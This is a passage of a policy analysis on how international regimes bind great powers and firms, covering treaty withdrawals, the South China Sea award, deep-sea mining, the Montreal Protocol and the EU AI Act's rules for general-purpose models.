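Governments changed their minds even though the text had not changed since April. Threats are the most obvious reason, but not the only one. Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed the plan as oil exporters, and many Greek shipowners disliked it. Some governments may also have had second thoughts about the cost as adoption approached, and American pressure gave them an excuse to say so.

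The IMO's Net-Zero Framework seemed to recover in 2026. In September, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that it had survived negotiations largely intact despite American efforts to weaken it. But another week of talks in late November produced no agreed text. *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) reported that several delegations were now arguing that the treaty the IMO was amending did not permit any compulsory payments.

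On 4 December, IMO members again postponed adopting the plan to decarbonize ships, until October 2027 at the earliest. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries still supported the basic design and a handful blocked progress. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reports that governments may replace the plan with a weaker one that starts more gradually and raises less money. The rules take effect 16 months after adoption, so they would start in early 2029 at the earliest.

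The United States thus avoided the rule by preventing its adoption, without leaving the IMO or breaking any of its regulations. Membership helped because it gave American officials a seat in the talks and a vote on adjournment.

Shipowners still face some charges, because the EU makes ships that use its ports, including American-owned ones, buy permits for part of their emissions. From 2027, the permits must cover all emissions subject to the scheme. This fits what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects, which is that middle powers, regional institutions or private networks will have to build any order that follows the great powers' defection. But a regional charge covers far fewer voyages than a global one, and the US can put pressure on the EU too.

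Tuvalu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas, says it may take its case to the International Court of Justice or the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. If it won, it would still depend on governments to carry out the ruling.

### The South China Sea award

China claims most of the South China Sea and marks its claim on maps with a line of dashes. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case against it under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had ratified. China refused to take part. In July 2016 five arbitrators unanimously rejected China's claim to historic rights over resources throughout the area inside the line. They also found that China had unlawfully stopped Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough Shoal, a reef west of the main Philippine island. China called the award null and void. The convention makes such awards binding but has no body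 that can enforce them.

If legal rulings restrain great powers through reputation alone, China's conduct should have changed after the 2016 award. One early improvement came that October, when Chinese coastguard ships let Filipino boats fish near Scarborough Shoal again, though not inside its lagoon. But President Rodrigo Duterte had just visited Beijing and agreed to set the award aside. China may have been rewarding him for that, and the award gave him at most something to bargain with.

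China's broader conduct did not improve. Stephen (2018) noted in *Will International Institutions Fail Again?* that China was militarising disputed territory even as others rejected its legal position. In 2023 and 2024 its coastguard repeatedly used water cannon against Philippine supply boats, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb in a clash in June 2024. In September 2025 China announced a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal, which it could use to justify tighter control. Since 2016 its officials have put less weight on the line of dashes and more on rights around the islands they claim, but China has not withdrawn its ships.

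Other governments changed their positions more than China did. At first, most UN members made no public statement about the award and only a few called on China to comply, so Stephen's claim that most had rejected China's interpretation overstates the early response. Support grew from 2020, when Indonesia cited the award in a letter to the UN and the United States endorsed its main findings. In 2023 India called on the parties to respect the award, and by then more than two dozen governments had done so.

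This support gives the Philippines a shared legal basis for joint patrols and diplomatic protests, and makes it harder for China to get its claims accepted in negotiations. But the effect of the award is hard to separate from the effect of anger at what Chinese ships were doing. The Philippines opened four more bases to American forces in 2023, and it would have had good reason to do that even without the award.

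China has also not built an artificial island at Scarborough Shoal, though it built them at several other reefs before 2016. The award could explain this restraint, but in March 2016, four months before the arbitrators ruled, President Barack Obama reportedly warned Xi Jinping against building there.

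## Withdrawal, expiry and staying out

A state that cannot get a veto or an exemption can often leave the treaty instead. It gives notice, waits, and may then lawfully do what the treaty forbade. Some treaties expire on a fixed date, and some states never join a treaty but act much as its members do.

### How a state may leave a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits withdrawal from a treaty on only a few grounds. Under Article 54, a state may leave when the treaty allows it or when all the parties agree. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 permits a state to leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

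Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform what they still have to do under the treaty. A state can't rely on a change that resulted from its own breach. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, reports that nobody has ever won a court case with this argument. He thinks governments seldom need it, because most treaties let them leave with a short letter that gives no reasons.

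Exit clauses vary a good deal. Huikuri (2023) contrasts the International Monetary Fund, which a member can leave at any time, with the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. Arms control treaties usually require a withdrawing state to give a reason. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let either party withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The withdrawing party had to describe the events, but it alone judged whether they were serious enough.

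Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied how common exit clauses are. According to Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, 60 per cent of the 142 treaties in their random sample had one. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The notice period was usually twelve or six months. Most of the sampled treaties were between two states, so the figures may understate how common exit clauses are in agreements among more states.

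Withdrawal ends only a state's future duties under the treaty. The state remains responsible for earlier breaches and must still obey any rule that is also customary law, such as the ban on using force.

A determined government can leave an organisation whose founding treaty has no exit clause, as Indonesia did with the UN in 1965 and the Soviet Union and its allies did with the World Health Organization (WHO) in the 1950s. Helfer found that such states came back within a few years. They accepted the fiction that they had only stopped taking part, and often paid some of the dues they had missed.

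### Easy exit and deep commitments

Helfer argues that the right to leave can make states willing to promise more. Suppose a government sees a four-in-five chance that it will gain 20 from a treaty and a one-in-five chance that it will lose 100. On average it would lose 4, so it stays out. If it could leave in the bad case and lose only 30, it would gain 10 on average and would join.

But a government that must close factories or scrap weapons to comply will hesitate if the others may leave the following year. Helfer accepts this, and thinks negotiators must set exit terms that are easy enough to attract members but strict enough to deter those who would leave for a passing advantage. *The Continent of International Law* (2016) argues that details such as notice periods achieve much of this balance by stopping states from using exit clauses in ways that disrupt cooperation.

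A formal model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) reaches the opposite conclusion from Helfer. In the model, an agreement's depth affects the chance that a member will later abandon it, and this possibility makes it best for states to cooperate less deeply from the start. Helfer compares a treaty that has an exit clause with one that doesn't, while the model compares a world in which states may leave with one in which they never would. Both can be right if governments can always leave in practice, because the risk of withdrawal then exists even without an exit clause, and the clause only makes it less harmful.

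An exit clause limits what a great power gives up by staying in a treaty to what it would lose by leaving. A notice period raises that limit by delaying the benefits of leaving. If a forbidden weapon is worth 10 units a month to a government, it forgoes 60 units during six months' notice. But the government can use the time to prepare. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002 and broke ground on a missile defence site in Alaska two days later.

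### Three arms treaties and North Korea

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the exit terms of earlier treaties and proposes four months' notice for an AI treaty. The table compares four departures from nuclear treaties, including the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids most states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

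| Departure | Notice | Stated reason | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States from the ABM Treaty, 2002 | Six months | The treaty hindered defence against terrorists and "rogue" states | Russia called it a mistake and abandoned the START II treaty |
| United States from the INF Treaty, 2019 | Six months | Russia had fielded a banned missile | NATO supported Washington, and Russia suspended the treaty too |
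| End of New START, 2026 | None required | None required | Russia said it would keep to the limits if the United States did |
| North Korea from the NPT, 2003 | One day, added to the notice of 1993 | Hostile American policy and a resolution by the nuclear inspectorate | Many members refused to recognise the exit |

Leaving the ABM Treaty did the United States little harm at first. Three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, the United States and Russia signed a new treaty to cut their deployed strategic warheads by about two-thirds. Russia's withdrawal from START II was a loss, since that treaty would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it had never entered into force.

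Withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty may have harmed the United States more in later years. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences and said Russia had built them because of the withdrawal. If the weapons were a response to American policy at all, they were mostly a response to the missile shield itself, which Russia would have wanted to defeat even if no treaty had ever banned it. The treaty had restrained the Reagan administration in the 1980s, when Congress defended the agreement and the Soviet Union could threaten to build many more missiles. By 2002 Russia was much weaker, so its likely response worried Washington less.

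In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile within the banned range, which Russia denied. If the accusation was right, the treaty had failed to restrain Russia even before it ended. Russia did not give notice and leave, and cheating in secret would have served it better because the United States remained bound. The Trump administration also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build as many of these missiles as it liked.

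The United States tested a formerly banned missile 16 days after leaving the INF Treaty, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024, and in August 2025 it ended its self-declared moratorium on deploying such missiles. European allies are now more exposed than they were in the 1990s. But they would also have been in danger if the treaty had stayed in force while Russia kept its banned missile, so the American exit can explain only part of the danger.

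New START expired without the United States or Russia having to withdraw from it. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two presidents used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same. There was no formal agreement on his offer by the time the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. Days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay below the limits as long as the United States did.

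Neither state now has a legal duty to hold back, and neither can send inspectors to the other. Their restraint in the first months after expiry is weak evidence of a lasting norm, because fitting extra warheads to existing missiles takes months and sometimes years. Expiry was also politically easier than withdrawal, because no president had to announce an extraordinary event and each government could blame the other for the lack of a successor.

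North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before the three-month period set by Article X ran out. (Finke incorrectly gives the period as six months.) When it left in 2003, it claimed that it had only one day of notice left to serve. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in an interview quoted by Helfer that withdrawal did not get a country "off the hook of the Security Council".

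The Council did not punish North Korea for leaving. It imposed sanctions in 2006, after missile launches and a first nuclear test, and by the end of 2017 it had banned the country's exports of coal, textiles and seafood. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korean exports fell by about 86 per cent in 2018. North Korea kept its weapons, so its government evidently valued them more than the lost trade.

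India and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, offer a rough comparison with North Korea. After they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States and Japan cut off aid and loans, but Washington lifted most of its sanctions by the end of 2001 and agreed to nuclear trade with India in 2008. North Korea was punished far more heavily, but its broken commitment to the treaty may not be the only reason. Washington wanted India as a partner and needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, while North Korea threatened two American allies. Any permanent member of the Security Council could also have vetoed the UN sanctions on North Korea. In 2024 Russia, by then receiving North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored those sanctions.

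### What states lose after leaving

Members that stay in a treaty seldom punish those that leave. Helfer points out that the treaty gives them no right to do so, and they may want to leave one day themselves. Even a great power finds it hard to organise penalties from outside the treaty. American law allowed trade sanctions against countries that ignored the international whaling rules, including countries that had left the whaling convention. Yet the United States never imposed them, because it had more important business with whaling nations such as Japan.

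Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, found that withdrawing from a treaty hurts a state in later agreements, and that this effect spreads further into other areas when the withdrawal does more material harm. Schmidt counted 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010 but only 572 cases in which one state left while others remained bound. Helfer's count of 1,547 exits between 1945 and 2004 is higher partly because it includes states that left an old treaty together, often to join its replacement.

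Schmidt looked at how often other states ratified agreements with a state before and after it left a treaty, and compared the change among fellow members with the change among non-members. Over the seven years after the exit, fellow members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the leaver than they otherwise would have. Non-members showed no similar drop, although they had heard the same news. This fits poorly with the idea that leaving one treaty gives a state a reputation for unreliability everywhere. Schmidt thinks fellow members react more strongly because the leaver abandoned a promise to them and left them to bear the consequences.

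A state that had never joined would not face this penalty, so it is a real consequence of membership, though a modest one. It may be smaller still for a great power, because a trade or security agreement without the United States is often worth much less to the other parties. The estimate also can't fully separate the effect of withdrawing from the effects of whatever caused the withdrawal. A quarrel with other members could both lead a state to withdraw and reduce its later cooperation with them, without changing its cooperation with outsiders.

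In further research, Schmidt finds that withdrawing from a treaty speeds up reform of that treaty but hinders reform of others. A government that leaves to force changes may therefore get them but make its other negotiations harder. The United States got the changes it sought when it left and later rejoined the International Labour Organization.

### The Paris Agreement and the withdrawals of 2026

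The United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice. Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal on 1 June 2017, but members could not give notice until three years after the agreement entered into force, and they then had to wait a year before leaving. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again 30 days later. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect on 27 January 2026.

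The notice rules kept the United States in the Paris Agreement for most of Trump's first term. They had little effect on American policy, because the administration began dismantling climate rules at home while the country was still a member. Each country sets its own target under the agreement and faces no penalty for missing it. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted plans due in February, according to Finke. Trump could therefore have stayed and ignored the agreement with almost no legal consequences, but he chose to leave because he valued the announcement itself.

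Tufts University's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* reports that 67 per cent of Republicans supported leaving the Paris Agreement and 80 per cent of Democrats opposed it. The split over the INF Treaty was similar. When opinion divides this way, a president loses few of his own supporters by withdrawing, and the next president can win credit by rejoining. Other governments then have to assume that an American commitment may last only four years.

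Other countries criticized the withdrawal but did little else. The chair of the group of least developed countries called the first exit a "betrayal", and other members reaffirmed their commitments. No other state has left. Arias concludes in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements will the public follow* that a wave of departures is unlikely because public support for such agreements remains largely intact elsewhere. Still, some institutions decay when their most powerful member leaves. To explain why only some do, *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) examines whether other states can take over the lead and how much authority the institution has.

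On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered his government to leave 66 more international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. For the UN bodies, the order defined leaving as ending participation and funding as far as American law allows, which a president can do quickly. Leaving a treaty takes longer. The list included the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. The convention requires a year's notice, so the United States could not legally leave it before January 2027. Rejoining it might also be harder than rejoining the Paris Agreement was in 2021, because lawyers disagree about whether a president would need a new Senate vote.

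In 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and the WHO. The UNESCO withdrawal was due to take effect at the end of December 2026. The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid its dues. It gave the notice, but the WHO said the United States still owed about $260 million. The legality of the exit is open to dispute, but nobody can force the United States to pay or to attend meetings.

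So far, the withdrawals have harmed others more than the United States. The WHO has had to cut its budget and staff, and the UN bodies on the list lost American funding. The United States has given up votes, posts and some early information about disease outbreaks, but no government has imposed sanctions on it. Any effect on later agreements would take years to show. Helfer warns that repeated exits damage a state's reputation much as repeated breaches do, which applies better to this series of withdrawals than to any one of them.

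Washington's choice of which bodies to leave also helps explain why leaving did it little harm. It stayed in the WTO, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the International Maritime Organization, where in 2025 it used its seat to help stop a charge on ships' emissions. American officials said they wanted more influence in standard-setting bodies where they compete with China. A government first leaves the bodies where membership is worth least to it, so the exits from climate bodies can't show that leaving the IMF would also do little harm.

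### Nuclear tests and landmines

If great powers follow a rule that does not bind them, they may be responding to a norm, or they may not want to do what the rule forbids.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. In early 2026 nine of them had not, including the United States and China, which have signed it, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet the last American test was in 1992, the last Soviet one in 1990 and the last Chinese one in 1996. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since 1996, and none of them has signed the treaty. As of early 2026, the last known full-scale test was North Korea's in September 2017.

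The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't have caused the American and Soviet pauses in nuclear testing, which began before it existed. It probably did affect China and France, which both hurried through a last series of tests in 1995 and 1996. They would have had little reason to hurry if they had expected to remain free to test.

The United States has refrained from testing since then in large part because it has not needed to test. It has carried out more than a thousand tests, compared with about 45 by China, and its laboratories can check its weapons with computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. If everyone resumed testing, China would probably learn more than the United States.

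In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret low-yield test in 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring stations could not confirm it. Trump apparently wanted to match his rivals, but a full test in Nevada would have taken years to prepare, and the laboratories had not asked for one. These practical reasons explain the lack of a full test at least as well as the norm against testing does.

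The United States has also stayed outside the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. It scattered more than 100,000 mines in the 1991 Gulf War but has used almost none since. In 2014 and again in 2022, it adopted most of the convention's rules as its own policy everywhere except the Korean peninsula. Part of the reason is that mines were of limited use to American troops who had to patrol and rebuild Iraq and Afghanistan, but the treaty obligations of US allies may also have mattered. The army reportedly brought about 90,000 mines to the region for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and did not lay them. Britain and Australia, which also took part in the invasion, belonged to the convention and could not help anyone use mines.

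A treaty can therefore discourage outsiders as well as members from acting against its rules. Comparing the two groups will then understate the treaty's influence, because the outsiders have changed their conduct too.

The restraint weakened when mines became useful again. In November 2024 Biden agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which needed them to slow Russian infantry. In December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cancelled the 2022 limits and ordered a new policy within 90 days. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the convention for the same reason. All five gave the required six months' notice in 2025, and their exits had taken effect by late February 2026. Ukraine could not leave this way, because a state at war when its notice runs out remains bound until the fighting ends. It instead announced that it was suspending the convention, which the text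 does not allow.

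## How rules made by states reach companies

Treaties normally bind states rather than companies, so a company that ignores a treaty suffers only if a government acts against it. Its home state, where it is incorporated, can refuse it a licence or prosecute it. A host state, where it operates, can send inspectors or seize its equipment. Ports used this host-state power when they detained oil tankers that lacked separate ballast tanks, whatever flag the ships flew. A market state, where its customers are, can keep its products out.

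A company can therefore act alone if one strong state protects it, but only to the extent that it can get what it needs inside that state. Suppose a treaty bans a product, the company's home state permits it anyway, and every other country closes its market. A company that would make 80% of the product's sales at home loses the other 20%, while one that would make only 20% at home loses 80%. Other governments can also stop a company that depends on foreign ships, engineers or lenders, even if all its customers are at home.

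### Who controls the deep seabed

No state owns the ocean floor beyond national waters. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, this seabed and its minerals are the common heritage of humankind, and the International Seabed Authority (ISA) in Jamaica controls all mining there. Every party to the convention automatically belongs to the Authority, which has more than 170 members, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The main targets for mining are polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Many lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico.

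A private company needs a member state to sponsor it to get a contract from the Authority. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), both subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The subsidiaries received their contracts in 2011 and 2012, and each contract covers about 75,000 square kilometres, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*.

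These contracts allow exploration but not commercial mining, for which the Authority still has no rules. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that it has been drafting them since 2014 and that talks will continue into 2027. By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause until scientists know more about the damage mining would do. Other members complained about the delay. Many contractors had slowed their exploration and blamed the missing rules. A company that stayed inside the regime was spending money on a deposit it might not be allowed to mine for years.

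The United States never joined the convention. President Reagan rejected it in 1982 because of its seabed provisions. A 1994 agreement rewrote many of those provisions to meet rich countries' objections, but the Senate has never approved either text. The United States instead has its own Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American citizens and companies to mine in international waters. Congress intended the act as a stopgap until a treaty was ready.

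### The Metals Company turns to Washington

In March 2025, just before the last day of a meeting of the Authority's Council, The Metals Company's American subsidiary announced that it would apply to mine under the 1980 law. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. The following month President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. The Metals Company now relies on the protection provided by the order's paragraphs on international waters, which appear to have been added after it lobbied for them, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

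In January 2026 NOAA began to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit at the same time. The Metals Company's subsidiary applied for both the next day and raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. This area partly overlaps the seabed that NORI and TOML explore under contracts with the Authority, as Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) points out.

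Whether the United States is breaking the law is disputed. It has not accepted the convention, and it regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas. Critics reply that the Authority's exclusive control has become customary law, which also binds non-members. If they are right, the United States has the same duty as a member, but the Authority has no contract, vote or benefit to take away from it.

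### What the Authority could take away

The Authority does have ties to The Metals Company. In July 2025 its Council asked for information from contractors at risk of breaching their contracts. Bloomberg Law's *Seabed Regulators to Question Mining Firms Seeking US Licenses* (2025) described this as an indirect reference to the company. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, then looked into whether NORI and TOML had failed to comply. The most serious penalty available was refusing to extend their contracts.

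NORI and TOML responded by suing the Authority in June 2026 before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. They complained that the Authority had not given them notice or explained why it had singled them out. On 18 July the judges unanimously ordered it to follow due process and give both companies enough information to respond. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) stresses that the orders did not decide the dispute itself. The Authority could therefore continue its inquiry, provided it followed the orders. Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company were thus seeking the protection of the convention's court while another was applying to mine outside the convention.

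Later that month the Authority extended NORI's contract, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported. Many Council members had insisted during the debate that the inquiry was a separate procedure. At the same session, Council members unanimously backed the Authority's exclusive mandate, and Belgium called for investigating all legal means of enforcing the rules. But the Assembly also gave seabed mining companies provisional observer status, which the environmental group WWF called the wrong signal at the wrong time, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026).

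The inquiry is a real burden of belonging to the Authority's system. A second Canadian firm, Deep Sea Minerals, has also turned to the American system, but it has no contract with the Authority and no sponsoring state. The NUS Centre for International Law concludes that the Authority is effectively sidelined in that firm's case. Both firms are seeking the same kind of permission from Washington, but only The Metals Company has to answer to the Authority, pay for litigation against it and worry about losing contracts.

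So far this consequence has been too small to change what the company does. Losing its contracts would also hurt it less once it had an American permit for some of the same seabed. A harsher response might backfire by giving the next company a reason not to seek a contract from the Authority. NOAA had already received more than ten applications by late January 2026.

### Partners and investors

Foreign governments could do the company more harm than the Authority can. Article 139 of the convention requires members to ensure that their nationals, and any companies their nationals effectively control, follow the seabed rules. *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* (2026), an analysis from UiT, a Norwegian university, argues that this duty could block the American route. Applicants must show NOAA that they will have the necessary technology, and most plan to get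 it from partners abroad. One applicant listed four suitable survey ships, all registered in the Bahamas, the Cook Islands or New Zealand, which are members of the Authority.

The Metals Company depends on Allseas, an offshore engineering group with Swiss and Dutch companies. Allseas would collect the nodules with its ship *Hidden Gem*, which flies the Maltese flag. Switzerland, the Netherlands, Malta and Canada all belong to the convention, and any of them could make the project much harder by barring its own companies or ships from taking part. But most members have not begun to write the Article 139 duty into their national laws, according to UiT.

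The legal risk made several partners question their ties to the company, as Bearak (2025) reported in *Seabed-Mining Firm Faces Legal Questions Over Controversial Trump Policy*. But in November 2026 Allseas was still preparing its ship, and PAMCO, a Japanese smelting company, was planning changes to its plant to process the first nodules, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026).

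PAMCO's role could force Japan to take a position. Processing on land does not count as an activity on the seabed, so Article 139 probably doesn't cover it. But Article 137 prohibits members from recognising rights to minerals that anyone has mined outside the convention's rules. A strict government could refuse to treat PAMCO as the lawful owner of nodules mined this way. Japan has been working more closely with the United States on critical minerals, so it has little incentive to be strict.

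Money also constrains The Metals Company. At the end of September 2026 it had about $123 million in cash and available credit, and its operations had used $19.4 million in the previous three months. At that rate it could last about six more quarters, but starting to mine will cost more. It has chosen a smaller and cheaper system for the first two years, and it is seeking support from American agencies for a processing plant in Texas. Gibson Dunn's *Mining of the Deep Sea* (2025) warned investors that they might be funding a breach of international law, which may have made private money harder to find. But a company trying to start a new industry would have trouble raising money anyway. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company's shares rose by 13 per cent on the morning of 9 November, when it announced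 that NOAA expected to decide on its application by mid-December.

That decision would only certify the application. NOAA must still study the environmental effects before it can issue a permit. The company hopes to have the permit before it tests its collection system at sea in the last quarter of 2027. NOAA had expected to decide on certification by the end of October but needed more time to review over 1,600 public comments. Two conservation groups have also sued NOAA for certifying a separate exploration application, arguing that it withheld documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The delay and the lawsuit come from American law, so neither results from membership in an international regime.

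### How the Montreal Protocol closed markets

The Montreal Protocol required its members to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its negotiators expected producers to try to avoid the cuts by moving to countries outside the treaty and exporting from there. The protocol therefore required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of its entry into force in 1989. Members later had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and stop importing products containing CFCs from them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Non-members were exempt from these restrictions if they showed that they met the protocol's limits.

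The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this design changed countries' incentives. Suppose a small country would save 10 by staying out and using cheap CFCs, and its trade in the restricted goods is worth 20. If members account for a fifth of that trade, staying out costs it 4, so it does better to stay out. If they account for four-fifths, staying out costs it 16, so it does better to join. Each country that joins makes it more expensive for the rest to stay out. Members also have a reason to carry out the threat, because a trade ban keeps production from moving abroad and undoing their cuts.

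From 1990, rich members also paid into a fund that covered poorer members' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had made the fund a condition of joining, so the trade restrictions only partly explain their decisions. The restrictions probably mattered more to South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators and joined in 1992.

### DuPont's change of position

DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had long opposed strict limits, but in September 1986 it supported an international agreement to restrict production. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and DuPont had reason to fear that Congress would act alone again and leave foreign competitors free to keep selling, whereas an international limit would bind them too.

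DuPont still didn't want to stop producing CFCs in early March 1988, when its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify doing so. On 15 March a scientific panel led by the American space agency NASA reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. The dates suggest that the scientific findings determined when DuPont acted, but the treaty made the decision much less costly. Substitutes were more expensive than CFCs, and few customers would have bought them while CFCs were cheap and plentiful. Large chemical companies were also better placed than small ones to develop substitutes. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont saw a commercial advantage in regulation for this reason.

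### Whether the treaty caused the cuts

Downs and colleagues doubted that the protocol had caused the early cuts in CFCs. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler reached a similar view in 1997, after examining emission cuts by 61 countries in the late 1980s, before the protocol required any. The cuts followed the pattern they would expect if each country had weighed only its own costs and benefits. Richer countries, for example, tended to cut more.

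The Montreal Protocol hardly constrained the United States, which had good reason to cut CFCs alone. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the protocol's cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. With the treaty, the benefits would rise to about $3.6 trillion. These figures depend heavily on the value placed on future lives, but the benefits exceed the cost by so much that the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off.

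Murdoch and Sandler's evidence weakens Barrett's argument less than it first appears to. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, so companies that cut production in 1988 and 1989 may have been preparing for limits they knew were coming. The early cuts were also the cheapest, because manufacturers could make many spray cans without CFCs. Barrett's argument relies mainly on what happened later, when members agreed to give up CFCs completely and nearly every other country joined.

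It is hard to tell how much the trade restrictions contributed to this outcome, because members seldom had to apply them. That could mean the threat worked or that it was not needed. Most plausibly, the richest countries would have made large cuts anyway, and the restrictions stopped companies elsewhere from taking over the business those countries gave up. The protocol therefore constrained weaker states and their industries more than it constrained the United States.

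Every state has joined the Montreal Protocol, but that did not guarantee that companies would comply. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Further air measurements by foreign scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam manufacturers had been using the chemical illegally. Only the Chinese government could enter the factories. It increased inspections, and emissions fell sharply by 2019.

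### Selling AI models in Europe

The European Union can regulate foreign companies without a treaty because most large companies want to sell in its single market. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to respect copyright, document how the models work and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft.

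The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order changes and, in serious cases, remove the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

For an American developer, these duties are, like the minimum tax, a cost of doing business abroad rather than a membership cost, and it can avoid them by staying out of the European market. Suppose it earns a profit of 20 in Europe. It will comply if doing so costs 5, but if it has to delay a model everywhere, at a cost of 30, it would do better to leave Europe out of the launch. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable.

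This significantly limits the EU's power, because some of the most serious risks may arise before a model reaches any customer. A company that trains a model in California and uses it there only for its own research may never place it on the European market. The Act also exempts models that governments use exclusively for military purposes. A state can regulate products sold in its market much more easily than what a foreign company does in its own country.

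### The code of practice and American pressure

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that gives developers an agreed way to comply with the Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties apply whether or not a company signs. The Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Companies that did not sign would have to show compliance in other ways and could expect more requests for information.

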